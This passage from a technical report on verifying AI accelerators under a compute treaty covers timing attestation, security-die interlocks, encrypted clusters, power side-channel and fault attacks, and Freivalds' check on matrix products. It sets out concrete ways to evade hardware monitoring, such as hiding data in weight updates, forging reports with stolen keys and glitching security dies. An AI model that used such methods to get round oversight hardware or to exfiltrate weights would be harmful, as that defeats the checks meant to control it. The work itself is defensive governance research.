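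Li and colleagues also considered a card that sends the challenge to a faster computer elsewhere. Even if that computer calculated instantly, the messages would take at least 1,152 nanoseconds to travel there and back over the card's Ethernet connection. The card needed only 827 nanoseconds to calculate the checksum itself, so the helper's answer would be at least 325 nanoseconds late, which is a narrow margin. A more efficient version of the protocol gave the card more work per challenge, and this work took longer than the ideal helper's round trip. That version could detect the helper they had actually built, which took about 44 microseconds, but perhaps not a perfect one.

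In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to Nvidia's A100 accelerator. Their checksum program kept the chip at 99 percent of peak performance and took 0.4941 seconds on average. When they added one do-nothing instruction to the program's loop, the average rose to 0.4977 seconds. Even the fastest run then took 0.4966 seconds, which was over the 0.4964-second limit they had set for the unmodified program.

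That result came from a version without an important protection. The full design rewrites some of its own instructions during the calculation to stop an attacker from running altered code while checking a clean copy. This slowed the A100 to 75 percent of its peak, leaving spare capacity where an attacker could hide extra instructions. Another version restored full performance, but a server processor then needed 8 to 39 minutes to check the answer, which Ivanov and colleagues consider impractically long. They believe a GPU manufacturer could remove the conflict with its knowledge of the hardware and perhaps one added instruction.

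A security die could time the test. *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation* provides a precedent, the first timing test built around a TPM. The same paper reports that an ordinary version of the test detected altered code across six hops of a company network, even though the alterations slowed the response by only 1.7 percent on average. However, a small security die would struggle to calculate the expected answer. Even for the simplest A100 test, which took half a second on the accelerator, server processors needed 22 to 102 seconds. Someone would probably have to calculate the answers beforehand, as VIPER's verifier does, and load them into the security die in secret.

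These tests assume that the device has no outside helper fast enough to meet the deadline. In a data centre, very fast links connect thousands of identical accelerators, so each has many potential helpers. Li and colleagues solve this for a single computer by testing the fastest devices first and keeping them busy until all the others have passed. A treaty body could similarly test every declared accelerator at the same moment, briefly pausing the host's work, but an undeclared accelerator nearby could still help a device under test.

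The tests also require the verifier to know exactly how fast the hardware is, which is very hard to establish when the compute die is closed. The extra instruction in the A100 test added only about 0.7 percent to the running time, so a die that secretly ran 1 percent faster during tests could hide the delay. The designer could also build a circuit into the memory controller that redirects reads to a clean copy without adding any delay. Both VIPER and SAGE assume unaltered hardware, which excludes such tricks. Measuring a sample of compute dies would not reveal the true maximum speed either, since all of them could share the same hidden function.

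Timing is therefore most useful when the verifying state trusts the designer. If the United States were checking American accelerators in a Chinese data centre, it could get exact specifications from the manufacturer and use them to detect firmware the host had replaced. Li and colleagues note that malicious code might delete itself before a test and return afterwards, so the tests would have to be frequent and hard to predict. If the accelerators were Huawei's, the United States would have to set its deadline using figures from a company the host can pressure.

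## What changes if all traffic must pass through the security die?

A security die beside the data path cannot guarantee that messages to and from it get through, because the compute die relays its outgoing reports and incoming licences, challenges and updates.

Encryption and signatures stop the compute die from reading a report or altering it unnoticed. If the security die also numbers its reports, the compute die cannot pass off an old one as new. But the compute die can still delay or discard a report, and neither encryption nor signatures can prevent that. Even a delay can be harmful, for instance when a verifying state tries to estimate a chip's distance from how quickly it answers.

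### Treating silence as an alarm

Petrie and Aarne suggest a remedy for a related problem, accelerators that someone has broken into. Each accelerator frequently sends an "all OK" signal, and inspectors investigate any that miss one. Under the same rule, a covert adversary gains little by suppressing reports, because a missing report prompts an investigation.

The rule works better if each report gives a running total since the security die first started, because the next report to arrive then covers any that went missing. The compute die can then only delay the reporting of an unfavorable total. If the treaty allows a day without a report, the example fleet can perform at most about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3.5 percent of the cap, before its reports are overdue.

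The drawback is false alarms, because AI hardware fails often. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta traced 78 percent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. At the same rate, the example fleet of 100,000 accelerators would have about 54 interruptions a day, or nearly 1,600 in the 29 days it needs to reach the cap. Not all of these would silence a security die, but maintenance and network faults would add others.

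A longer deadline removes most of the alarms, since a machine that restarts within the hour can report before anyone investigates. It does not help with accelerators that fail permanently, because a dead accelerator looks the same remotely as one the host has moved to a secret site, and someone has to go and find it. The host could hide a few deliberately silenced accelerators among those that really failed, but hardly the thousands it would need to break the cap.

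When a report is missing, the verifying state also cannot tell who or what is responsible. The compute die may have dropped the report, the host may have blocked it somewhere in the building, or a cable may have failed. If the verifying state's own industry designed the compute die, a hidden function could suppress reports to make an innocent host look guilty, and the host would find the accusation very hard to disprove.

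Designers could give the security die its own slow link, so that its reports need not pass through the compute die. Data centres already run a separate management network for monitoring their machines, and a report of a few hundred bytes needs almost no bandwidth. The host would still control the cables, so the verifying state would still need the missing-report rule. The security die would also still depend on the compute die for most of the contents of its reports.

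### The interlock

The flexHEG interlock deals with both problems by putting the security die on the only route into and out of the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne describe it as treating the accelerator as a black box, since the security die needs only the compute die's inputs and outputs, not the details of how it does its arithmetic. The designer can therefore disclose less, and engineers can adapt the same security die to new accelerators more quickly.

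An interlock can record instructions as they arrive, measure the data leaving, and stop the flow of data, all without the compute die's cooperation. It also sends its own reports. It could refuse to pass more data until it receives a signed acknowledgement of the last report, so that a host that blocked the reports would also halt its own work.

An interlock built into the accelerator die would be the hardest to tamper with after manufacture, but a dishonest designer could wire a path around it inside the closed silicon. Auditors could examine the interlock's silicon if it were in a separate chiplet, the memory stacks or a network relay.

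The security die has to cover every external link, wherever it sits. ServeTheHome lists three kinds on Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 accelerator: NVLink to other accelerators, a version called NVLink-C2C to the main processor, and PCIe. Auditors would have to trace each link, and any test connections, to the security die. They can do this from the package's wiring, without opening the compute die.

The network card that Petrie and Aarne favour for a first version covers much less, because it carries data between racks but not the NVLink traffic within one. The 72 Rubin accelerators in Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack could train a model together without any of their exchanges reaching an interlock on the network cards. Petrie and colleagues also allow several AI chips to share one enclosure and one guarantee processor, which may leave a similar gap.

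This gap is tolerable for a cap of 10²⁶ operations. The rack's peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic is 1.26 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At a fifth of that rate, the share assumed for the example fleet, one rack would need more than 12 years to reach the cap. A rule about smaller workloads would also need an interlock on NVLink.

### Forming an encrypted cluster

Interlocks in different packages have to recognise one another before their accelerators can work together. Petrie and Aarne's protocol for this uses two kinds of encryption. With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message using a device's public key, but only that device can decrypt it. Symmetric encryption uses one shared key for both steps and is much faster, so the protocol uses it for most of the data.

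1. The operator declares which accelerators may send data to which others, giving each device's unique identity.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists the devices to which its own accelerator must send data.
3. It obtains their public keys. In one version it asks an outside governance body for permission, and the body returns the keys with an approval certificate, possibly limiting the bandwidth or the time. In the other version it looks up the keys in a local table.
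4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that the sender has approval.
7. They load it into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

The compute die never holds a session key, so it cannot bring an unapproved accelerator into the cluster. The security die encrypts everything the compute die sends before it leaves the package, and an accelerator without the key cannot read it. In the version with outside approval, the verifying state also learns the layout of every cluster before work begins. It could, for example, refuse to approve clusters of more than 1,000 of the example fleet's accelerators. A cluster of 1,000 would need nearly eight years to reach the cap.

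The accelerator's manufacturer would normally compile the local table, but for a treaty Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own table, so that anyone can check whether the tables agree. Otherwise a manufacturer could add the keys of devices without a genuine guarantee processor.

Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because accelerators often send the same data to many others at once. If 1,000 accelerators all communicate with one another, they need 1,000 keys, whereas a separate key for each pair would mean about 500,000. Every recipient therefore holds the sender's key, so someone who breaks into one guarantee processor can read everything its sources send to anyone and can forge messages in their names. Petrie and Aarne propose that senders occasionally sign a hash of what they have sent, using a private key that the recipients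 lack. This would expose forged messages but would not stop the eavesdropping.

Some network switches do arithmetic on the data they forward, such as adding up results from many accelerators. They must decrypt the data to do this, so each would need its own guarantee processor.

### An interposer that polices its chiplets

*2.5D Root of Trust*, by Nabeel and colleagues, applies the same idea inside a single package, with the checks in an active interposer. Its 64 ARM Cortex-M0 cores, which are very simple processors, are spread across four chiplets, and four more chiplets hold shared memory. Nabeel and colleagues assume that the chiplets run malicious code or contain hardware backdoors. Only the interposer and the final assembly have to be trustworthy.

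The layout itself prevents several attacks. Each chiplet connects to a port in the interposer, which delivers only the traffic addressed to that chiplet. A malicious core therefore cannot read, alter or divert messages between other chiplets. The port also adds a fixed identity number to each outgoing request, so one core cannot pose as another or insert itself between two that are communicating.

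Shared memory needs more than this, because every core has legitimate reasons to use it. A monitor in front of each memory chiplet applies two kinds of rule. An address rule specifies which core may read or write a range of memory, and a data rule forbids a core to write a particular value, such as a secret key, to a given range. The monitor blocks any request that no rule permits. Every refusal takes as long as an approval and returns the same error message, so a malicious core cannot use refusals to map the protected memory.

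In simulations, the monitors stopped a core from overwriting another core's result in a joint calculation, and from copying a secret key into a forbidden region. But the data rule looks easy to evade because it compares the data with a fixed pattern, so a core that flipped every bit of the key before writing it would get it through.

Adding the security features made the slowest signal path 1.13 percent slower, raised power consumption by 12.95 percent, and increased the total length of wiring by 32.79 percent. The dies did not have to be larger. These figures are for monitors with 16 address rules and 16 data rules each. Most of the overheads roughly doubled each time the number of rules doubled.

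Nabeel and colleagues do not cover activity inside a chiplet, side channels (information leaks through physical effects such as timing or power use), or attacks by the people operating the machine. These exclusions suit their intended customer, a government agency that buys chips on the open market and runs them on its own premises. Under a treaty the operator is the host state, so the sealed enclosure would have to provide the protection that the study assumes. The exclusion of activity inside a chiplet matters even more, because an accelerator does its arithmetic there. An interposer of this kind could enforce rules on what the compute die sends and receives, but it could not count the operations in between.

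The simulated system is also far slower than an accelerator. Its slowest path takes just under 10 nanoseconds, which allows about 100 million cycles a second. A monitor that checks one 32-bit transfer per cycle can handle about 0.4 gigabytes a second, whereas an H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory. Faster and wider circuits would close much of that gap, but the study does not show what they would require.

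Nabeel and colleagues considered putting a separate security chiplet on a passive interposer but rejected it. All communication between the other chiplets would have to pass through it, making it a bottleneck, and a trusted factory would have to make both the chiplet and the interposer. An earlier version, *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* by Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2019), described the chiplet more cautiously, as a central routing node that might limit bandwidth. An active interposer avoids the bottleneck by spreading the checks across many ports.

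A treaty that relied on this design would require auditing the interposer as thoroughly as the security die. Nabeel and colleagues note that designers can confine the interposer's logic to a small region, so the trusted factory only has to make a small chip.

### The cost of keeping up

How serious the bottleneck is depends on which links the security die has to cover. Petrie and Aarne estimate the work of encrypting each of the H100's connections with AES-GCM, a standard method that hides data and also reveals any change to it. The encryption puts the data through 14 rounds of about four operations each, or roughly 50 operations per byte. The check for changes adds about half as much again, for a total of about 75. At the H100's peak of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the NVLink traffic would take up

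900 × 10⁹ bytes a second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4 percent

of the chip's computing power. The same sum gives 11 percent for the memory and 0.5 percent for PCIe. (The formula that Petrie and Aarne print for PCIe repeats the memory's bandwidth by mistake, but the correct figure of 128 gigabytes a second does give their answer.)

Accelerators have changed a good deal since then. Nvidia lists 19.2 terabytes a second to memory and 3 terabytes a second over NVLink for each Rubin accelerator, both lower than its original targets (Amir, 2026, *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*). Nvidia gives no rate for 8-bit integers, so the shares for Rubin below use its peak of 1.75 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. They are only a rough guide, because encryption works on integers.

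| Connection | H100 bandwidth | Share of H100's computing power | Rubin bandwidth | Share of Rubin's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3 TB/s | 11% | 19.2 TB/s | 8% |
| Other accelerators (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 3% | 3 TB/s | 1.3% |
| Wider network (through PCIe on the H100) | 128 GB/s | 0.5% | 450 GB/s | 0.2% |

The shares have fallen because computing power grew about ninefold while NVLink's bandwidth grew a little more than threefold. This doesn't help the designer of a small security die much, because the die has to encrypt all the traffic itself and will probably be made on an older manufacturing process. Rubin's NVLink now carries as much traffic as the H100's memory did. The fastest network cards that Petrie and Aarne mention can process 100 gigabytes a second, a thirtieth of that amount. Rubin's link to the main processor adds as much as 1.8 terabytes a second for each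 pair of accelerators.

Delay is easier to manage than traffic volume. AES-GCM encrypts data by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits, which hardware can prepare before the data arrives. The combining step then takes almost no time, and the code that reveals changes to the data can follow separately. But the designer must ensure that the hardware never uses the same starting number twice with one key, because a single repeat could let an attacker work out secret key material.

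Commercial systems already encrypt at these speeds. According to StorageReview, the Vera Rubin NVL72 protects data across the whole rack and encrypts every bus. That suggests the speed is achievable, but such encryption could also hinder an interlock. If the compute dies encrypt their own traffic, a security die between them cannot inspect it. The security die would have to accept only unencrypted data and encrypt it itself.

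The heaviest traffic, between the compute die and its memory stacks, can probably stay outside the interlock because it never leaves the sealed enclosure. The security die can treat the compute die and its memory together as the black box, but it then cannot independently inspect the memory's contents.

Petrie and Aarne also describe a check that requires less computation, for a security die that cannot encrypt everything. Two guarantee processors share a secret random seed that determines whether each block of data carries a genuine authentication code or a fake one. The receiver checks a random selection of the genuine codes, so an attacker cannot tell which blocks are safe to alter. If the receiver effectively checks one block in 100, an attacker who alters a single block has a 99 percent chance of going undetected, but one who alters 500 has less than a 1 percent chance.

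This greatly reduces the work but leaves the data readable. An accelerator outside the approved cluster could then read it, which would make the limit on cluster size much less effective. Petrie and Aarne suggest always authenticating the most important messages, such as those that report operation counts.

### Hidden content in permitted traffic

Even a perfect interlock has to let legitimate traffic through, and a dishonest compute die can hide other data inside it. During training, accelerators constantly exchange long lists of numbers, such as corrections to the model's weights. The last binary digit of any one number makes almost no difference to the result. Suppose the compute die replaces that digit in one 16-bit number out of every 625. The hidden data then makes up one bit in 10,000, or 0.01 percent of the traffic. On a 900-gigabyte link that comes to

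900 × 10⁹ × 0.0001 = 9 × 10⁷ bytes a second,

which is 90 megabytes a second, or 7.8 terabytes a day. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the hidden channel could carry the whole model in two and a half hours. On Rubin's NVLink the same fraction would come to 26 terabytes a day.

NVLink leads only to other accelerators, so this channel would mainly help them cooperate on work the host has not declared. To secretly send a model out of the building, the compute die would have to use the link to the wider network. At 0.01 percent of that link's 128 gigabytes a second on the H100, sending the same model would take about 18 hours.

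The interlock's encryption does not prevent this, because the sending security die encrypts the hidden bits along with everything else, and the receiving one decrypts them and passes them to its compute die. If the compute dies share a master design, the receiving one can find the hidden bits. Statistical tests are unlikely to help either, because the compute die can scramble its hidden data first, and the last digits of such numbers already look close to random.

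The security die could overwrite those digits with random ones, which would destroy any data hidden there but slightly reduce accuracy. It would have to parse the number format to do this, which gives up some of the advantage of treating the accelerator as a black box. The compute die could also hide its data elsewhere, for example in the order or size of its messages.

A limit on total outgoing traffic slows a leak even if nobody finds the hidden data. If the interlocks around a data centre together let out at most one megabyte a second, an 810-gigabyte model would take at least nine days to leave, even if every permitted byte were part of it. Such a limit might suit a site that only trains models, but a busy commercial service would need to send out far more.

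Petrie and Aarne propose a more selective limit for data entering a cluster. The interlock hashes the incoming data, and an auditor later confirms having inspected data with the same hash. Small amounts may enter without an explanation, but the interlock logs them so that they cannot build up unnoticed. If only one gigabyte of unexplained data could leave the cluster each day, stealing the Llama model would take 810 days.

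The same allowance would be extremely hard to apply between accelerators. A link running at 900 gigabytes per second carries about 78 petabytes a day, so the security die would have to account for all but one byte in 78 million. It could do that only if it had the correct value of each number to compare with the one sent.

The official reports are a much narrower channel, but they go straight to the verifying state, which may have close ties to the compute die's designer. If each of the example fleet's 100,000 accelerators reports a 64-bit operation count every hour, the counts total at most 19 megabytes a day, and stealing the Llama model that way would take more than a century. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into four reports if the compute die supplied the count and could choose every bit. Rounding each count to three significant figures would leave room for about 10 bits per report,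 so the key would need at least 26 reports, which would take one accelerator a little over a day.

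## Can the compute die interfere with the security die through shared power, clock and heat?

An interlock controls the data that passes between the dies, but dies in one package also affect each other physically. They often draw current from the same supply, return it through the same ground connections, and heat one another. When a large circuit switches on, the supply voltage dips briefly, and other circuits on that supply slow slightly until it recovers. A compute die with voltage sensors could measure small dips to learn about the security die's calculations. It could also cause large dips that make the security die miscalculate.

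*2.5D Root of Trust* excludes such attacks from its threat model, so its guarantees do not cover them. A later review by two of the same researchers, *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, describes physical attacks on chiplet-based AI hardware as realistic.

### How the power supply can reveal a key

The power that a circuit draws depends slightly on the data it is processing. This can be enough to break a cipher such as AES, even though a 128-bit key has too many possible values to try one by one. The circuit processes the key as 16 separate bytes, each with only 256 possible values. For each value, an attacker can predict how the power draw would vary over many encryptions and compare the prediction with measurements. The correct value should match best, so finding the whole key takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 comparisons. A recording of the power supply during one encryption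 is called a trace. Because the measurements are noisy, researchers usually judge the difficulty of an attack by the number of traces it needs.

Signing keys can be easier to read. In a simple implementation of RSA, a common signature method, the chip works through the key bit by bit and uses more power whenever a bit is 1, because it performs an extra multiplication.

### Measurements between chips and dies

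Most of the evidence comes from FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can rearrange with software. *Remote Attacks on FPGA Hardware* (Gnad, 2020) describes an attack between two FPGAs on one board. One encrypted data with AES, while the other had a sensor that measured how far a signal travelled along a chain of gates in a fixed time. A lower voltage slows the signal, so the distance indicates the voltage.

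Small capacitors near the chips smooth out brief changes in voltage. With them removed, the correct value of a key byte began to stand out after about 20,000 traces, compared with about 2.5 million with them in place. Even 2.5 million traces correspond to only 40 megabytes of encrypted data. The test favoured the attacker in some ways. The AES circuit had no protection against power analysis, the researchers had connected the two chips to a common supply, and the attacking chip received a signal at the start of each encryption.

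Schellenberg, Gnad and colleagues also attacked RSA on this board (*Remote Inter-Chip Power Analysis Side-Channel Attacks at Board-Level*, 2018). The key had only 224 bits, far fewer than a real system would use, but Gnad notes that longer RSA keys are usually easier to recover this way because each step takes longer. The survey *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* (2020) describes another experiment in which sensors on an FPGA recovered an RSA key after nine encrypted messages on average. The attack also worked when the encryption ran on an ordinary processor that shared the FPGA's power network.

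*Reading Between the Dies*, by Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer, tests hardware closer in layout to an AI package: large FPGAs made of three dies on a passive interposer, which also carries the dies' power. One die sent a message by switching thousands of small oscillators on and off, and another read it from the changes in voltage. This worked on all five FPGAs tested, four of them in Amazon's and Huawei's clouds. The fastest version carried 4.6 megabits a second with about 97.6 percent accuracy. The power supply therefore connects the dies strongly enough to carry data, but the sending die was deliberately transmitting, and an honest security die would produce a much weaker signal.

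The evidence for key theft between chiplets is still a simulation. *Spying Across Chiplets* (Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues, 2026) modelled a tiny circuit that combined an 8-bit input with an 8-bit key and passed the result through one step of AES. It then calculated the signal that a metal plate on a second chiplet would pick up across a 20-micrometre gap. The signal was distorted, but after a simple correction it revealed the key from 256 traces. The model left out the capacitors that would normally reduce such leakage, and it simplified the wiring and materials. Di Natale and colleagues write that the results prove only that a signal can leak, and they urge caution about the signal's strength.

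Heat leaks information much more slowly. Giechaskiel and colleagues report that thermal channels between FPGA circuits in earlier work carried less than one bit a second, even when the sender cooperated. Temperature changes far too slowly to reveal the individual steps of an encryption.

A shared power supply also lets compute dies in different packages communicate without crossing an interlock. In *Cross-board Power-Based FPGA, CPU, and GPU Covert Channels*, Giechaskiel and colleagues sent data from a GPU to an FPGA through a shared power supply unit. Such a channel would be too slow for training a model, since even the 4.6 megabits a second measured inside one package is about 1.6 million times slower than the H100's NVLink. But even at one bit a second, it could deliver a 256-bit key in under five minutes.

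### Causing errors

A circuit takes longer to finish each step when its voltage is lower. If the next clock pulse arrives before the step is finished, the circuit stores a wrong result.

*FPGA-to-CPU Undervolting Attacks* (Mahmoud, Hussein and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates such errors in a small embedded chip that combines an FPGA with ordinary processor cores on a shared 0.85-volt supply. Power-hungry circuits on the FPGA pulled the processor's voltage down to 0.68 volts without any change to the board. The processor then got multiplications wrong, with up to six incorrect bits in a result.

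These errors appeared only when the processor ran at 1.59 GHz or more, above its rated maximum of 1.5 GHz. Errors in AES encryption were harder to produce and occurred only in a narrow range around 1.65 GHz. At higher speeds the processor stopped responding, and Mahmoud and colleagues found it easier to crash it than to corrupt its calculations. A security die running well below its maximum speed would therefore have a useful safety margin.

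Errors can still be more dangerous than crashes. In a follow-up article, Mahmoud, Dervishi and colleagues (2022) showed how an attacker could work out an AES key by comparing faulty outputs with correct ones. An error can also disable a check. Petrie and Aarne describe how a voltage glitch as a chip checks a firmware signature can make it accept unauthorised firmware. On a security die, a similar error might let through a forged licence or a false update to the treaty's rules.

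The clock needs the same protection. If the security die takes its clock from the compute die, the compute die can send a pulse too early and cause an error without touching the voltage. It could also slow the clock down to make licences last longer. A separate ring oscillator on the security die would only partly solve this, because its speed varies with voltage and temperature, both of which the compute die can influence. If the oscillator ran 1 percent slow, a one-week licence would last an extra hour and 40 minutes.

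### How a kilowatt accelerator differs

The chips in these experiments use far less power than an AI accelerator. Nvidia's B200 can draw 1,200 watts, which would be 1,500 amperes at 0.8 volts. There seem to be no published measurements of either kind of attack in a package of this class, and the extra power has opposite effects on the two attacks.

The compute die's own activity makes spying harder. A small security die might use a watt or so, and the activity beside it would obscure the tiny variations in power that depend on a key. But the compute die's designer controls that activity, and could have the die pause its arithmetic for a few microseconds whenever the security die signs something. The designer could also build in better sensors than an FPGA allows. Even with poor measurements, an attack can succeed by collecting a large number of traces. *On-Device Power Analysis Across Hardware*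 describes an attack on a microcontroller's AES circuit that measured power with only the chip's own analogue-to-digital converter, which turns voltages into numbers, though it needed 160 million traces.

Disturbing the security die probably becomes easier, because the compute die can change its current by 150 amperes by turning a tenth of its load on or off. However, accelerator makers already have to keep the voltage steady through large changes in load. A security die made on an older process would also probably need a different voltage, and therefore its own regulator.

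The danger of spying also depends on how often the security die uses a key. If it signs one report an hour, an attack that needs 2.5 million traces would take 285 years, while one that needs nine would take nine hours. Putting the security die in the path of the accelerator's traffic gives the compute die much more to measure, because encrypting that traffic uses a key far more often. On a 900-gigabyte-per-second link, the security die would encrypt about 56 billion 16-byte blocks a second, so 2.5 million would pass in 44 microseconds. A circuit this fast works on many blocks at once, which blurs the signal and would raise the number of traces needed, but the supply of traces is almost unlimited. With a stolen session key, an accelerator outside the approved cluster could read that device's traffic.

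### A stolen key and a stopped die

The most damaging secret to steal would be the private key that the security die uses to sign its reports. Anyone who had it could sign as the audited die, and the verifying state could not tell the forgeries from genuine reports. A host could block a report that showed too many operations and send a forged one with a lower total. It could also move an accelerator to a secret site while an ordinary computer kept sending the accelerator's daily "all OK" signal. If the verifying state's own industry had designed the compute die, a stolen key could instead be used to forge evidence against an innocent host.

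The theft would also cast doubt on earlier reports, because the verifying state would not know when the key was stolen. Commitments it had already received would still be binding, but any report sent since inspectors could last be sure the key was secret would be worthless as evidence.

A fault that only stops the security die does much less harm. If the security die is in the path or controls the power, engineers can design it so that the accelerator stops too. If it sits beside the path, the compute die would keep working, but the missing report would lead to an inspection. Stopping the security die also adds little to the sabotage a malicious compute die could carry out, because the compute die could stop working itself.

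Designers should therefore make the security die shut down when it detects a problem, even at the cost of some unnecessary interruptions.

### Defences

Petrie and Aarne's requirements for a guarantee processor include several of the necessary protections. The processor's cryptography must not reveal secrets through timing or power use, the processor must withstand voltage glitches, and nobody should be able to falsify its claims with a stolen key.

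The most direct protection is a separate power supply. Giechaskiel and colleagues recommend independent supplies for the dies of a shared FPGA, although they expect large performance and energy overheads. These should be much smaller for one small security die. The separation is rarely complete, because the regulators usually draw on a common source further upstream. The GPU experiment shows that signals can cross between boards through such a source. Capacitors also give only partial protection, as in Gnad's test, where they made the attack take about 125 times longer but did not prevent it.

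Sensors can detect abnormal voltages, temperatures and clock signals and erase the keys in response. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* suggests putting them in a trusted interposer, where the makers of the other dies could not tamper with them. But in *Chypnosis*, Tajik and colleagues (2025) found that a very rapid drop in voltage could halt a chip without setting off its sensors. The chip's memory kept its contents, and physical probing then recovered secret bits. *Chypothermia* (2026) describes a way to get past clock sensors with extreme cold. The compute die could not carry out the probing, so these attacks are mainly a concern when the host has opened the package. They still show that a chip can leave its normal operating range without its sensors detecting it.

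The sensors' sensitivity is also a compromise. If they react to small changes, normal swings in the accelerator's load may trigger them and erase the keys. A dishonest compute die could also trigger the sensors deliberately, but this would only stop the security die.

Leak-resistant cryptography makes the remaining signals less useful to an attacker. One method, masking, splits each secret value into random parts that change from one calculation to the next, so that no single part reveals the secret. This usually increases the number of traces an attacker needs, but it makes the circuit larger and slower. The security die can guard against induced errors by repeating important steps and comparing the results, or by checking each signature before releasing it. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using several processors that check one another, although processors on the same power supply might suffer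 the same error.

Because the security die is open to audit, specialists from both sides can measure its leakage directly. In Gnad's tests within a single FPGA, an oscilloscope picked up the secret somewhat more clearly than the built-in sensor did. If auditors with good laboratory equipment cannot recover the key from a very large number of signatures, recovering it from a neighbouring die will probably be difficult too. The auditors should repeat the test in the finished package, where a sensor could be closer to the security die than any laboratory probe.

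A minimal interface limits the attacker's opportunities. If the compute die can request signatures at any time, it can collect traces quickly, so the security die should sign on its own schedule and limit how many requests it answers. It could also create a new signing key each day and use its permanent key only to certify the new one.

Every device should have its own keys, so that one theft does not compromise the whole fleet. This works well against someone who breaks into a few packages, but less well against a hidden function in the compute die's master design, because each of the 100,000 compute dies could extract the key of the security die beside it. Deriving the key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure, another option that Petrie and Aarne discuss, protects it from scanning while it is not in use. But power analysis can still reveal the key when the security die uses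 it to sign a report.

An interlock can make a stolen signing key less useful by requiring each acknowledgement from the verifying state to contain a hash of the report it answers. If the host replaced a genuine report with a forged one, the hash in the acknowledgement would not match the report the security die had sent, and the die would stop passing data.

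## Can the compute die's results be checked without trusting it?

Some calculations are much easier to check than to perform. Solving a large sudoku takes time, but anyone can quickly check a finished grid against the rules. If the compute die's work has this property, a small, slow security die could check the results without trusting the hardware that produced them.

Most of the arithmetic in AI is matrix multiplication, and Rūsiņš Freivalds published a fast way to check it in 1977.

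### Freivalds' test

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Suppose the compute die multiplies two matrices A and B, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, and reports the product C. The ordinary method takes *n*³ multiplications. The test takes far fewer:

1. The checker picks a random column of *n* numbers, *r*.
2. It multiplies B by *r*, then multiplies A by the result, which gives A(B*r*).
3. It multiplies C by *r*.
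4. It accepts C if A(B*r*) and C*r* are equal.

Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes only *n*² multiplications, and the test does this three times. For matrices of 8,192 × 8,192, the cost relative to the full multiplication is

3*n*² ÷ *n*³ = 3 ÷ 8,192 ≈ 1/2,700.

A correct product always passes. As an example of a wrong one, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the compute die reports 51 instead of 50. With *r* = (1, 1), the checker gets (41, 93) from A and B but (41, 94) from the reported product C, so it rejects the answer. With *r* = (1, 0), it would have multiplied the wrong number by zero and missed the error.

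If every entry of *r* is 0 or 1, a wrong product passes at most half the time, and *k* independent rounds reduce the chance to at most 2⁻ᵏ. Drawing the entries from a larger range lowers the chance per round. *Maverick* (2026) gives the bound for a finite field, a number system with a fixed number of values in which arithmetic wraps around like a clock. A wrong product passes with a probability of at most 1 divided by the number of values, because the error cancels only if one entry of *r* has exactly the right value. With 2⁶¹ − 1 values, that is less than 1 in 2 × 10¹⁸ after one round.

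Moving the data for the test takes longer than doing the arithmetic. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that ten rounds of the test on an H100 took 2.5 percent as long as multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, although they required only 0.4 percent as many operations. Data movement would slow a security die even more. At the example fleet's rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, an accelerator finishes one such product in about 2.7 milliseconds. At two bytes per number, the three matrices take up about 400 megabytes. To test every product, the security die would have to read nearly 150 gigabytes a second, which is more than the H100's whole PCIe link can carry. Testing one product in 100 would reduce this to about 1.5 gigabytes a second.

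The saving also depends on the shape of the matrices. *Maverick* points out that the test saves nothing when the original task is to multiply a matrix by a single column. A language model mostly does this when it writes for one user, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Commercial servers usually handle many users together. With 64 users, each weight matrix multiplies 64 columns at once, and the test takes about 1/64 as much work as the multiplication.

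### Room for small errors

AI accelerators mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. The hardware rounds after each addition, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions. A(B*r*) and C*r* involve different sums, so they will differ slightly even when the compute die has done the multiplication correctly. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), which uses Freivalds' test to check work done on GPUs, therefore accepts any difference below a small tolerance.

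A dishonest compute die can also introduce any error below that tolerance without being detected. *Kernel Contracts* reports that when single entries of a product were altered, the test never detected changes half the size of its threshold and always detected changes 1.5 times the threshold. A die could use small errors to hide data in the last digits of its results, or to push millions of results slightly in one direction, which might degrade a model over a long training run. Skipping a large part of the work would be harder to hide, since that would usually cause larger errors.

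Choosing a tolerance for rounding error is hard when nobody trusts the hardware. In *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026), a protected processor checks a GPU's results using a tolerance measured from honest GPU runs. If the compute die's designer is a suspect, the verifying state cannot be sure that any run was honest, and a die that rounded carelessly during the measurements would widen the tolerance. Auditors could instead calculate the largest legitimate error from the number format and the size of the matrices, though such worst-case bounds tend to be larger than the errors that occur in practice.

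Whole-number arithmetic removes the problem because it has no rounding that depends on order. But converting a model to whole numbers changes its behaviour. Lim and Yong (*Seal, Then Sample*, 2026) converted TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, and found that the original and converted versions produced the same next token about 85 percent of the time. The host would have to use the converted model for its real work, since checking a converted copy would reveal little about the original calculation.

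### Recomputing a random sample

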